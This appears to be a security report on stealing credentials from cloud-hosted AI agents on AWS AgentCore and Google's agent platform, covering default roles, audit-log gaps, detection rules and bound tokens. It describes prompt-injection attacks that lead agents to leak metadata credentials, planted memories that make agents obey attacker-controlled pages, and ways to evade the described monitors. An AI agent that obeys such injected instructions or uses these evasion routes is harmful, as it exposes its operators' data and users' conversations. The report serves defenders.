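AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* recommends storing such keys in AgentCore Identity, a service that manages them for the agent, to keep them out of the agent's code and logs. This helps if someone copies the source code, but an intruder running code inside the agent can presumably still request any key the agent is allowed to use.

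### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Attackers can now finish a mass theft of credentials before a defender who takes six hours to detect it can respond. On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one that took less than six hours from planning to completion. The attacker, who was probably after money, had first broken into an organization's cloud infrastructure. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to build a group of cooperating agents. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed their own technical problems and switched between network addresses without human help. They compromised thousands of third-party credentials, and their traffic appeared to come from the organization whose cloud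 they were using.

The attacker in this case used AI agents as tools, but neither ITPro nor Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, mentions cloud-hosted agents among the victims. Neither source breaks the credentials down by type or says how many the attacker used. The case is good evidence of how quickly an attacker can collect credentials, but it does not show how much short lifetimes would have helped. Any one-hour tokens stolen early in the campaign would have expired before it ended, while keys with no expiry date would have stayed useful until their owners discovered the theft.

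John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told The Hacker News that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". A case from a September 2026 threat report by the AI company Anthropic fits this prediction. The attacker went from a stolen token to full administrator rights in three hours, which Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, contrasted with the weeks that a new detection rule can take to go live in government. An attacker with full administrator rights can usually create new accounts and keys, and so keep access after the original token expires.

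Riley noted in September that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. A person had started the six-hour campaign and supplied its instructions. Riley's assessment may already be out of date. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Eight days later, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reported campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several platforms. A 90-day rotation schedule offers little protection against attacks at this speed, because a stolen key will almost always remain valid until the attack is over.

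## June and July 2026: what logs show of a stolen credential

The theft of a token is hard to notice because the thief only copies it. The evidence is in the logs, if the company has switched on the right ones. In mid-2026 BeyondTrust described how such an attack appears in Amazon's logs. In July Elastic, which makes log-search software, published rules for detecting one.

### What Amazon's audit log leaves out

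AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, separates management events, which are mostly changes to a customer's set-up, from data events, which are uses of what the customer has set up. By default, it records only management events. According to BeyondTrust, AgentCore's management events cover creating an agent, interpreter or browser and assigning a role to it. Starting a session and sending in code are data events.

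The default log therefore records an attacker creating a new interpreter to give it a powerful role, but not one sending code to an existing interpreter, as Sood did. Customers can switch on data events for each type of resource for an extra charge. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* warns that a busy gateway can quickly produce thousands of entries.

Even a data event gives only the caller, the time, the caller's network address and the agent or tool involved. It does not include the submitted code, so the entry for an employee who draws a chart looks much like the entry for one who steals a credential. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other logs:

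| Where the code ran | Log that holds the code | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | A log in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, of commands that callers send directly to the runtime | Yes |
| Code Interpreter | Application logs, with the submitted code and its output | No |
| Browser | None (the usage logs hold only details of the session) | Not applicable |

The runtime's log covers commands that reach the microVM without going through the agent's model. It would presumably not help against a malicious tool, which can read the credential without anyone sending a command to the runtime.

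These logs can also become a target. When BeyondTrust turned on the interpreter's application logs and repeated its attack, the log entry contained the stolen credentials because the interpreter had returned them as output. Anyone who could read the log could have used them until they expired. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Containing Credentials* gives a similar warning about keys that users paste into messages to an agent. A company that turns on detailed logging should therefore restrict who can read the logs, as it would for stored passwords.

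### The thief's requests carry the agent's name

When a thief uses a role's stolen credentials from another machine, CloudTrail attributes the requests to the role. Sonrai Security warned that these entries may be hard to distinguish from the interpreter's legitimate work, such as reading and writing files in S3.

If the order agent reads 2,000 files a day and a thief uses its role to read 300 more, all 2,300 log entries show the same role, and the agent could plausibly have made any of the requests. The company may not have these entries, because CloudTrail treats reading a file in S3 as a data event, which it doesn't log by default.

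The network address and the name of the program that made the request are more useful. The agent's own requests come from AgentCore, so a request from a home internet connection is strong evidence of theft. A thief using a rented AWS server is harder to identify.

The investigator still has to find out who took the credential. One way is to check who ran code in the agent or interpreter shortly before the role's first strange request. This requires data events, which AWS does not log by default. If the attacker used prompt injection through a company's chatbot, the caller in the log will usually be the chatbot's own account, so the investigator has to search the chatbot's records for the user.

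If the order, invoice and support agents all use one role, a suspicious log entry does not show which agent the attacker broke into.

### A service the agent has never called

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* (2026) avoids the attribution problem by checking which services a role calls. An agent's role normally calls language models, AgentCore, and logging and monitoring services. The rule ignores calls to these and to container image registries, and raises an alert when a role successfully calls any other service for the first time in seven days. It runs every five minutes.

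The rule would probably have caught Sood, because his first successful request with the stolen credentials went to AWS's identity service, which an interpreter rarely needs to call.

Elastic expects false alarms when developers connect an agent to a new service. The rule's seven-day memory will cause others. If 20 of a company's agents each produce a monthly report using a database they do not otherwise touch, the rule will treat every report as a first use and raise 20 false alarms a month. Elastic suggests excluding a role and service from the rule once someone has confirmed the use is legitimate. But then the rule also won't flag a thief who uses that role to reach the same database.

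The most serious misses involve thieves who use only the services the agent already uses. The rule compares services, not individual files or buckets, so if the order agent reads from S3 every day, a thief can copy everything the agent's role can read there without triggering an alert. The customer records and access keys in BeyondTrust's 2025 demonstration were all in S3.

The rule has other gaps:

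- It recognizes agents' roles by their names. The roles that AWS's console creates automatically fit the pattern, but a role called "order-agent" does not, unless the company adjusts the filter. Companies that have carefully created a separate role for each agent are probably the most likely to need this adjustment.
- It counts only successful requests. A thief who is testing what a role can do may get many refusals first, and the rule ignores them.
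- It ignores calls to language models and to AgentCore, so a thief can run up a large bill for models or try to reach other agents.
- It alerts only on the first use. If an analyst wrongly dismisses that alert, the thief's later calls to the same service cause no more alerts unless seven days pass without one.

Narrow roles make the rule more effective. If three agents share a role and between them use S3, a database and a password store, a thief can use all three services without doing anything new for that role. With separate roles, a call from the order agent's role to the password store would stand out, and the alert would identify the agent to investigate.

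### Prompts that ask for credentials

A second rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* (2026), looks for an earlier stage of the attack. It searches callers' messages to an agent for references to the metadata service, the names of AWS's secret keys, and common prompt injection phrases combined with words such as "password". It needs the runtime's application logs, which the customer must collect and pass to Elastic's software.

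The rule raises an alert even if the model refuses the request, so it can warn a company before a theft succeeds, but it does not show whether the attacker got anything. Elastic tells investigators to check CloudTrail for use of the agent's role outside the runtime around the same time. Alerts from both rules within the same hour would be much stronger evidence than an alert from either alone.

Security tests will trigger the rule, and so will messages that discuss the metadata service for ordinary reasons. An employee who asks an internal help desk agent how to replace a lost "secret access key" would trigger a high-severity alert, because that phrase alone is enough. Few customers would use the phrase with an agent that answers questions about orders, so the rule suits such an agent better than one that helps software developers.

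The rule matches particular words, so it can miss a request that an attacker has phrased differently. It also checks only the caller's message, which may be innocent if the agent later reads the attacker's instructions on a web page or uses a malicious tool. In XM Cyber's attack, which used such a tool, the user only had to ask for a currency conversion. When an attacker sends code directly to an interpreter, there is no prompt for the rule to check.

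Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* covers one of these gaps without extra logging on AWS. It reports when someone creates an agent or tool with a role attached, so it would reveal an attacker who builds a new interpreter around a powerful role. Companies that deploy agents automatically will get many false alarms unless they filter out their own deployment software. It does not detect the use of an existing interpreter.

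### Amazon's own alerts

In July 2026, AWS's threat detection service, GuardDuty, had a new option for AI workloads. Classmethod's *GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026) described it as still in preview. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, once a customer enables the option, it collects AgentCore's data events without the customer having to set up logging.

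AWS's alerts are less useful for this kind of theft. *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists three: unusual use of a language model, unusually large volumes of text sent to or from a model, and direct prompt injection. AWS rates all three as low severity by default. The first compares a caller's network address, software and choice of model with the caller's past behaviour. It could catch a thief who uses an agent's role to run models from a new address, but not one who only reads files.

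GuardDuty also alerts when someone uses credentials away from the machine they came from, which is closer to what an agent's owner needs. Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials* reported that AWS had extended this alert to containers from rented servers and Lambda, which runs short programs on demand. AWS's description of AI Protection mentions credentials stolen from rented servers but no equivalent for AgentCore.

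### What Google's audit logs record

Google makes a similar distinction. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* says that Admin Activity logs record changes to a customer's set-up and that nobody can switch them off. Data Access logs record the reading and writing of data. Customers have to enable them to see who uses their model endpoints, according to *Enable Data Access audit logs*. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, says Data Access logs are disabled by default for its own AI service. Cloud Storage also leaves them off by default, so a thief with the default identity's token could read all 40 buckets in the earlier example without creating an audit entry.

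Each project's audit logs cover only its own resources. If a company keeps its agents in one project and their data in another, it has to check the second project's logs for a thief's downloads. When Unit 42 used a customer's token to download Google's container images, the record would have been in Google's project, where the customer could not see it.

Attribution is also harder under the default identity, because every agent that uses it appears in the logs under the same name. Giving each agent its own service account would narrow the search to one agent, as separate roles do on AWS.

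API keys have a similar problem. While Leon was measuring how long deleted keys keep working, he watched a graph in Google's console that shows traffic by credential. It grouped the rejected requests under "apikey:UNKNOWN". He then tried a key he had deleted days earlier, and its requests appeared in the same group. His best guess is that Google keeps the link between a deleted key and its project in case the customer restores the key.

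Suppose a company has deleted a stolen key and sees 500 rejected requests in this group. They could come from the thief, or from a forgotten program that still uses another old key. The shared label makes it harder to find out whether the thief is still trying, or which legitimate program still needs a new key. Successful use of a stolen key remains visible, because requests that Google still accepts appear under the key itself. Leon considers the risk extremely low once the revocation window has passed.

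### Threat detection inside Google's agents

Google also monitors agents while they run. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists 39 detectors that watch the agent's environment and 14 that analyse logs, all in preview. The first group looks for signs such as known malicious programs, attempts to find private keys, and a command line connected to an outside machine. The last resembles what XM Cyber did on Agent Engine.

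Google enables this monitoring by default, but according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Platform Threat Detection*, the detectors inside the environment can monitor a project's agents only if the customer has enabled a separate interface, the Container Threat Detection API, for that project. The monitoring process can also take up to a minute to start, so it may miss an attack at the beginning of a run.

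One of the tools in Unit 42's agent requested the token and returned it, so the agent needed neither a command line nor a malicious program. The most relevant detector is Google Cloud's *AI Agent Anomalous Access to Metadata Service*, which reports that an agent has fetched a service account token. Google rates the finding as low severity by default, which makes sense because agents fetch these tokens in normal operation. Google tells investigators to look for related findings that might show the request was malicious rather than "a failure to follow best practices". It does not explain how the detector distinguishes an anomalous request from a normal one. The detector uses the agent's own logs, so it would presumably miss a request that was not recorded there.

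Other detectors could reveal a token's use after it is stolen by flagging repeated refused requests, attempts to create tokens for other accounts, and exports of database tables outside the organization. Google's list of detectors for agents includes none for downloads of ordinary files from Cloud Storage, though both research teams showed that the default identity could download them.

A Vertex AI rule listed by detection.fyi, a site that collects detection rules, instead reports when a user or service account runs a model from a network it has not used for this in the past 14 days. The same comparison would suit file downloads, because a hosted agent's requests should normally come from Google's own network. It would need Data Access logs and would miss a thief working from a machine in Google's cloud.

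### How well the alerts work

Elastic, AWS and Google describe these alerts without giving measured rates of detection or false alarms. Elastic does label its rule for keys pasted into prompts "Noise: Low".

Google Cloud's *Test Agent Platform Threat Detection* comes closest to a published test. It tells customers how to deploy a demonstration agent that sets off 13 of the 39 detectors with harmless samples, such as the standard file for testing antivirus software. Each simulated attack first waits 60 seconds so that the monitoring process has time to start. The test can confirm that alerts arrive, but it does not measure how often the detectors would catch a real attacker, and it does not cover the detector for metadata tokens.

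A company can test that part itself by taking a token from one of its own agents, using it from another machine to read a harmless file, and timing how long its staff take to notice. That time is *D*, the detection time in the exposure formula.

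## April to October 2026: one stolen Amazon role reached every agent in the account

In 2026 two research teams showed that the damage from one hijacked agent on AgentCore could spread to others, which would make an alert about that one agent less useful. The execution role that agents received by default also gave access to the other agents in the same AWS account (the unit in which an Amazon customer keeps its resources). Between the two reports, a third team counted the ways to steal an AgentCore role.

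### The role that came with the toolkit

In April 2026 Unit 42 published a study of the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line tool from AWS for deploying agents. When a developer launches an agent, the toolkit creates a runtime to host it, a memory store for its conversations, a repository for its container image and an execution role. The developer doesn't have to write any permissions.

The researchers read the permissions that the toolkit had written. Several of them covered every resource of their kind in the account, not just the ones belonging to the new agent. With this role, an agent could:

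- read and change the memories of any agent
- run code in any code interpreter
- download any container image
- invoke any other agent

Unit 42 called the result "Agent God Mode". The permission to use interpreters grants more access than it appears to, because an interpreter runs code under its own role. Sood had shown in 2025 that a developer could use an interpreter to act under that role, and the toolkit let every agent it deployed do the same.

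The permission to download images covered every image repository in the account, so a thief could also copy the source code of software unrelated to AI.

On Google's platform, the agents in a project shared one default identity. On Amazon's AgentCore, by contrast, the toolkit created a role when it deployed an agent, so two agents could easily have different roles and still be exposed to each other. Separate identities limit the damage from a theft only if their permissions are also narrow.

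### From a container image to another agent's conversations

A thief who wanted to read another agent's memories still had to name the memory store in the request, and the name ends in a string of characters that a stranger would not know. In Unit 42's example the string had ten letters. If AWS picks them at random from upper and lower case, there are 52¹⁰ possibilities, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A thief trying a thousand a second would need millions of years to go through them.

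The researchers didn't have to guess the name of another agent's memory store, because the role could also download images. They used one agent's role to obtain a credential for the image repositories, and with it downloaded another agent's image. The image contained a record of that agent's settings, including the full name of its memory store. Once they had the name, the first role's permission over memories let them read the other agent's conversations or plant false ones.

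Together, the two permissions gave a thief an agent's source code and its users' private conversations. Neither looks alarming alone. An administrator might accept read access to images because an agent has to start from one, and might consider the memories safe because nobody could guess their names. Unit 42 published evidence of downloading an image and finding the name. For the last step, reading the conversations, it relied on the wording of the permissions, but another team later carried that step out.

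*AgentCore or AgentSore*, an analysis by the security vendor Mitigant, lists the same four permissions and describes them as sufficient to compromise one agent from another.

Unit 42 reported the role to AWS on 17 November 2025, the same day it reported its DNS finding. AWS asked for more details in December and gave a substantive reply on 28 January 2026. It agreed with Unit 42's description of the role, saying that roles created automatically have "a flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system". AWS added a warning to the toolkit's documentation that these roles are for development and testing. It recommended that customers write a narrower role for each production agent, the same remedy as a custom service account on Google's platform.

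### Four ways to the same credentials

A broad role does harm only when someone takes over an agent or steals its credentials. In mid-2026 BeyondTrust mapped how someone who already has some access to a company's AWS account could do this. It found four places where AgentCore makes a role's credentials available to running code: the agent runtime, the Code Interpreter, the browser and the harness. The harness is a ready-made agent that AWS runs on the runtime, with a model, tools and memory chosen by the customer.

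The shortest route needs only one permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, which lets the holder run a command inside the microVM of an agent or harness. The command runs as root, although the agent's own program runs as an ordinary user. It can fetch the role's credentials from the metadata service and return them to the caller.

The command never passes through the language model, so instructions telling the model not to reveal credentials have no effect. Nor do guardrails, which are filters on what the model accepts and produces. The attack gives the same result every time, whereas prompt injection can fail because the model may not follow the injected instructions.

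The attacker needs the agent's identifier, which anyone with permission to list agents can look up. The route also works only if the agent accepts callers based on their AWS permissions. Customers can instead configure agents to require a signed token from a separate login system, and those agents reject the command.

For each of the four, an attacker can either use something the company has already deployed or create a new one. Creating one takes more permissions but lets the attacker choose the role:

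| Resource | Permissions needed to attack an existing one | Permissions needed to create and attack a new one | Can it run without a role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | 1 | 5 | No |
| Harness | 1 | 7 | No |
| Code Interpreter | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Browser | 2 | 4 | Yes |

Leaving out the role therefore protects only interpreters and browsers. For a runtime or harness, the company has to restrict who may run commands and what the role may do.

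BeyondTrust used an automation program to obtain the role's credentials through AgentCore's browser, even with the session token required. Browsers restrict the requests a web page can make to other addresses, which should prevent a page from opening a session with the metadata service. Those restrictions do not apply to the automation programs that customers use to control AgentCore's browser from outside the microVM. The credentials appeared as text on the page, so anyone watching the session in AWS's live viewer could have copied them too.

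Like Sood's and XM Cyber's attacks, all of these start from someone who already has permissions in the company's account, so they are a way for an insider to gain more access. How many insiders could carry them out depends on how the company grants permissions. AWS's ready-made policy for AgentCore, BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess, includes the permission to run commands, as does any policy that allows all AgentCore actions. The name BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess indicates broad access, unlike the name of Google's Viewer role. An administrator who gives developers this policy so that they can deploy agents also lets them take the credentials of every agent that accepts AWS callers.

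AWS advises customers to grant the permission only to people who need to run commands directly. BeyondTrust recommends using a service control policy to deny it across the organization, except for a few listed roles.

### A package name as a way in

In September 2026, BeyondTrust's researchers described an attack that starts outside the company. The AgentCore software development kit (SDK) is an AWS library that developers build into their agents. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two vulnerabilities in the SDK that could let attackers run commands in the sandbox and reach AWS credentials. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reported that the attacker only had to supply the name of a software package.

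A bulletin from AWS (2026) about the kit's function for installing packages helps explain how this is possible. An agent that analyses data may need to install an extra package in its interpreter, and the user's request may determine which one. AWS told developers who could not upgrade to stop passing users' text to the function and to allow only a fixed list of approved package names. That advice suggests that an attacker could replace a package name with instructions, which the sandbox would then carry out.

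AWS fixed that flaw in version 1.6.1 of the kit and said it affected versions from 1.1.3 onwards. The bulletin came out before BeyondTrust's findings and credits another researcher, Sergio Garcia, so the two may describe different flaws in the same part of the software.

An attacker exploiting such a flaw doesn't need permissions in the AWS account. Someone who can only talk to the agent may be able to run code in its interpreter, and if the interpreter has a role, that code can read the role's credentials. The fix also reaches customers more slowly than a change on AWS's own servers, because the kit is part of the agent's code. An agent keeps the vulnerable version until its owner upgrades the kit and redeploys the agent.

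### One message to one public agent

On 8 October 2026 the research team Zenity Labs published an attack it called AgentCorruption and presented it at the SecTor conference in Toronto. The attack combined a way in from outside with the broad default role. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the most detailed account of it.

Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with Strands, a development kit for agents, and gave it the kit's standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked the agent to fetch the contents of the metadata service and send them to a server the researchers controlled. The agent did so, which gave them the temporary credentials of its execution role. A version with a command line tool did the same.

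The credentials also worked outside AgentCore. From their own machine, the researchers used the role's permissions to:

- list every agent and memory store in the region
- download the agents' container images, including their source code
- invoke internal agents that nobody outside was supposed to reach
- read the private conversations of all users
- change conversation histories and long-term memories
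- retrieve the keys and passwords that agents used for outside services

The role covered agents in the same account and AWS region, a geographical area where Amazon has data centres. If a company had agents in Frankfurt and Virginia, one stolen role would have exposed only the agents in one of those regions.

This role was much the same as, or closely related to, the one Unit 42 had described in April, but Zenity's researchers got further with it. They could find the names of memory stores without an image, because the role could list the account's logs and that list showed which agents and stores existed. They also retrieved stored secrets, which Unit 42 had not mentioned. After a theft, a company would have to replace those secrets one by one.

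Suppose the retailer from the earlier example runs its three agents on AgentCore with the default role. Only the order agent is open to the public. An attacker asks it for its credentials, uses them to list the other agents, and finds one that drafts invoices. The company tried to restrict the invoice agent to its accounting software, but the stolen role can invoke any agent in the account. AWS therefore allows the attacker's request, and the invoice agent responds as it would to the accounting software.

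Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, and other reports emphasized that a single prompt was enough, which is true of the theft, the only new step in the attack. The later steps were ordinary requests to AWS with a valid credential, a pattern that Cornelißen points out cloud security teams have known for years.

The researchers built the agent themselves, so the test does not show how often a company's production agent would comply. A model with stricter instructions might refuse, and an agent without a web or command line tool could not have made the request. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reported no known case of criminals using the attack.

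### Memories that outlast the credential

Google's default identity could also change agents' memories, but neither research team had reported using that permission. On AgentCore, Zenity's researchers did change memories. They wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory that told each agent to fetch a certain web page before every answer and follow the instructions there. The attacker controls the page, so they can change the instructions at any time without accessing AWS again. Spcnet.it described planted entries that made an agent forward its future conversations to the attacker.

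The false memories weaken two of the remedies for a stolen credential. The role's credentials expire within hours, and a company can block the role in seconds, but the agent keeps reading the false memories from the store. Restarting the repaired agent under a new role does not help either if the agent uses the same memory store. Users would have no obvious reason to be suspicious, since they are still talking to the company's own agent.

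After such a theft, a company has to examine the memories of every agent the stolen role could write to and remove entries written since the theft. With the default role, that meant every agent in the region. If the company cannot tell which entries are genuine, it may have to delete all the memories, including the agents' records of earlier conversations with users.

### Why the February change was not enough

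AWS began requiring a session token for metadata requests from newly deployed agents almost eight months before the disclosure. According to Spcnet.it, this makes such attacks much harder, which is true for agents whose web tools can only fetch a plain URL.

But the model can still obtain the token through a command line, as BeyondTrust's tests in May 2026 confirmed, or through a web tool that lets it choose the request type and add headers. The attacker then has to get the model to make two connected requests instead of one.

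Zenity reported the chat attack seven weeks before the change, so its original demonstration does not show that the session token fails. In a passage that Cornelißen quotes, Zenity's researchers wrote that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level," because any tool that can send traffic out of the microVM can reach the metadata service.

This criticism is fair for web tools, which many agents need and which developers would not expect to expose a credential. It is less convincing for the command line, because a company that lets strangers talk to an agent with command-line access has given them a good chance of running commands, whatever the platform does about metadata.

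The February change also did not change the role's permissions. It reduced the number of ways to steal the credentials, but a thief who stole them could still do as much as before.

### What the fix changed

Zenity reported the two halves of the attack to AWS separately. Cornelißen dates the report on access to the metadata service to 25 December 2025 and the report on the broad role to 12 January 2026. On 25 February AWS said it was working on the cause. On 12 April it closed the first report as "informative", a label for reports that need no fix.

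Zenity found the default role unchanged when it checked on 22 June. When it checked again on 29 September, AWS had narrowed the role so that it could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS Secrets Manager. AWS had also tightened other permissions.

AWS made the change between the two checks, 179 to 278 days after Zenity's first report and 161 to 260 days after the report that concerned the role. If Unit 42 and Zenity were looking at the same role, AWS had known about the problem for eight weeks longer than that.

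If the order agent is deployed with the new default, an attacker who steals its role's credentials can no longer follow the route to the invoice agent. The credentials are still readable from inside the microVM, and the attacker can still do whatever the order agent is allowed to do.

The change's effect on agents that were already running is less clear. An execution role belongs to the customer, and permissions that a tool writes into it normally stay there until someone edits them, so a better template improves only the roles created afterwards. Until it has checked, a company that deployed an agent in spring 2026 should assume that the agent's role still has the old permissions.

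A company should check every role in its account, including those of agents nobody uses any more, because a single broad role, if stolen, can expose every agent. Suppose it has written narrow roles for 20 of its 21 agents, and the last is a forgotten trial that still has the old default role. The narrow roles stop a thief who gets into one of those 20 agents from reaching the others, but a thief who steals the trial's role can still read the other agents' memories, because that role includes permission to do so.

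### Who is responsible for a default

AWS does not accept that AgentCorruption was a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson said that the research described "expected and documented behavior". Google had similarly told XM Cyber that its services were working as intended. Both companies say customers are responsible for their agents' permissions. The researchers reply that a provider is responsible for the permissions it grants, because many customers will never change them.

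The providers are right that the remedy works. In Cornelißen's account, an agent with its own narrow role would have limited the damage to itself, even though its credentials were just as easy to steal. The providers also have a practical reason to leave the decision to customers, because AWS cannot know whether an order agent should read one bucket or five. If the default is too narrow, agents fail for reasons beginners will struggle to understand.

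But this reason does not apply to the permissions in dispute. The toolkit created the agent's memory store and image repository in the same operation as the role, so it had the information needed to limit the role to them. Few new agents need to read the conversations of every other agent in the account. AWS's change in the summer of 2026 is good evidence that a narrower default was possible all along, though it does not show how much work the change took or how many customers' agents relied on the old permissions.

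A more serious problem with the argument that the defaults were only for testing is that the toolkit's role covered the whole account. A test agent could therefore read the memories of production agents in the same account and download their code. Customers who followed AWS's advice and used the default role only for tests would still have needed a separate account for testing to be safe. According to Unit 42, AWS warned that the permissions were unsuitable for production and that customers should create their own policies, but neither piece of advice covers a test agent that shares an account with production agents.

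The warning also came late. AWS added it after Unit 42's report, when customers had been able to use AgentCore for months. Developers who had already deployed an agent had no particular reason to reread the page, and their agents would have worked just as well in production with the broad role.

The researchers' claim about customers' habits is plausible for this reason, but there is little direct evidence for it. Spcnet.it, judging from experience, describes a familiar pattern in which someone creates a broad role to get a service running quickly and nobody ever narrows it. Unit 42 gave no figure for how many production agents used the toolkit's role. The default is still a risk even if most customers replace it, because one agent that keeps it is enough to expose the rest of the account.

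AWS's handling of other flaws suggests where it draws the line. In July 2026 it fixed a fault in the harness, in which a caller could write a tool request into a message and have the harness run it, although only a model should make such requests. According to AWS (2026), a check on its own servers now rejects these messages for all customers. How much customers had to do themselves differed from case to case:

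| Problem | What AWS did | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| The harness ran tool requests written by the caller | Blocked them on its own servers by 31 July 2026 | Nothing |
| The development kit's package installation was unsafe | Released a corrected version | Upgrade the kit and redeploy their agents |
| The metadata service answered without a session token | Required the token for new agents from February 2026, and rejected calls to agents without that setting from 30 June | Change the setting on older agents, or redeploy them |
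| The default role covered other agents | Added a warning, and narrowed the role between June and September 2026 | Check the roles they already had and replace broad ones |

AWS acted fastest and most completely where the fault was in software that it runs itself. It has a good reason not to edit existing roles in customers' accounts, since doing so could break an agent that needs to call another one. That reason doesn't apply to new roles, yet AWS kept writing the broad permissions into them for at least five months after Zenity's report.

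Customer ownership is a weaker defence for Google, because Google chooses the role that Agent Engine's default identity gets. Customers can remove that role, but Google kept it as the default even after XM Cyber had reached a whole project's files and conversations by using permission to update a single agent.

Since changing the template, AWS has also previewed identities for individual agents at re:Invent, its annual conference, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2 December 2026). If these start with few permissions, as Google's agent identities do, a developer in a hurry would get a safe agent without having to write a role. Agents deployed earlier would still have their old roles. AWS could count how many of those roles still contain the toolkit's original permissions, which would be better evidence in the argument about customers' habits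 than anything the researchers can measure from outside.

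## November 2025 to late 2026: tokens that work only where they were issued

Narrow permissions, revocation and short lifetimes all leave a stolen token usable for a while. With Google's Agent Identity, available for testing in November 2025, Google's services should accept an agent's token only from a caller that also has a private key issued to that agent, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

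### A name, a certificate and a token

When a customer deploys an agent with Agent Identity, Google first gives it a unique name. The name follows SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying running software. Each name contains the customer's organization, project, region and agent ID, so an administrator who sees it in a log can tell which agent made the request. The customer grants permissions directly to this name.

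Google then issues the agent a certificate, a digital document that links the name to a public key. The agent has the matching private key and can sign messages with it. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures without learning the private key. According to Google Cloud, each certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.

Finally, the agent gets an access token from the metadata service, as it would with a service account. But Google ties this token to the agent's certificate, which makes it a bound token. Google also doesn't let other accounts impersonate an agent identity, so nobody can use the Token Creator role to create tokens for it, as they can for a service account.

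### Proving possession of the key

When a browser opens a secure website, the website presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key, but the browser usually doesn't prove its own identity. In mutual TLS (mTLS), the agent connecting to a service also has to identify itself. It presents its certificate while opening the connection and signs part of the exchange with its private key, which never crosses the network. The service checks the signature and confirms that the token is bound to the same certificate.

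This works only over a direct connection. Google also offers Agent Gateway, a checkpoint that applies a company's rules to its agents' traffic. The agent's connection ends at the gateway, so the agent's proof never reaches the service behind it.

Beyond the gateway, Google therefore uses DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which puts the proof in the request instead of the connection. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, describes the usual procedure. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. The agent then signs every request with the private key, and the service checks both the token and the signature.

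In Google's version, the agent's token contains an encrypted proof that Google creates when it assigns the identity, according to Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*. The gateway supplies a second proof for the service it is contacting, and Google's Context-Aware Access policy then checks that the same private key produced both. Google's identity service manages this key, apparently outside the agent's container, and the agent does not sign each request itself.

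### What happens to a stolen token

Suppose the order agent from the earlier example has an agent identity, and an attacker gets it to include its token in a reply. The attacker copies the token to a laptop and uses it to request a file from Cloud Storage. The token is genuine and hasn't expired, and the agent's identity has permission to read the file. If it were a bearer token, like the one in Unit 42's attack, Cloud Storage would return the file.

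With a bound token, Google also requires proof that the sender holds the private key. The laptop cannot supply that proof, so the request fails with error 401 and the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met", even if the company has not noticed the theft.

The three identities available to an agent on Google's platform differ in other ways too:

| | Default service agent | Custom service account (BYOSA) | Agent Identity |
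|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Google | The customer | Google creates it, and the customer grants its permissions |
| How many agents use it? | All agents in the project that keep the default | As many as the customer chooses | One |
| Does a stolen token work elsewhere? | Yes | Yes, unless the customer adds network restrictions | Not without the private key, unless the customer turns the protection off |
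| Can the customer create long-lived keys? | No | Yes, unless a policy forbids it | No |
| What does the customer have to revoke by hand? | The service agent's permissions in the project | The account itself, and any stolen keys | The agent's permissions, including those left behind when the agent is deleted |

### Cutting off an agent identity

The one advantage of a custom account is that the company can disable it. In Kabinet's small test, disabling a service account took about five seconds. Google describes no way to disable an agent identity, and Google Cloud notes that nobody can revoke that identity's tokens before they expire. The company has to remove or deny the agent's permissions instead, which typically takes two minutes and can take seven or longer. At four requests a second, an intruder could make about 480 requests in two minutes, compared with 20 in five seconds.

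If the intruder has not copied the private key, stopping the agent should also end the intruder's access, whereas a stolen bearer token would still work after the agent stopped.

An administrator who removes the agent's own roles may overlook the permissions it shares with other agents. Google suggests granting common permissions to all of a project's agents at once, and those grants remain in force. A deny policy that names the agent would override them for every permission the policy lists.

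When a company deletes an agent, the permissions granted to that agent remain in the project's settings. They have no effect, because a replacement agent gets a new ID, and therefore a new name, even if its code and display name are the same. This is useful after a theft, since the new agent does not inherit the old one's individual permissions. But the company has to grant the necessary permissions again and delete the old entries by hand.

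### From test environments to general release

In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended using agent identity only in test environments. Companies with a policy restricting which organizations' identities could receive permissions had to disable or rewrite it before they could grant an agent any permissions. The page described the SPIFFE name and the certificate but did not mention bound tokens. Google added support for them to its Python login library on 15 December.

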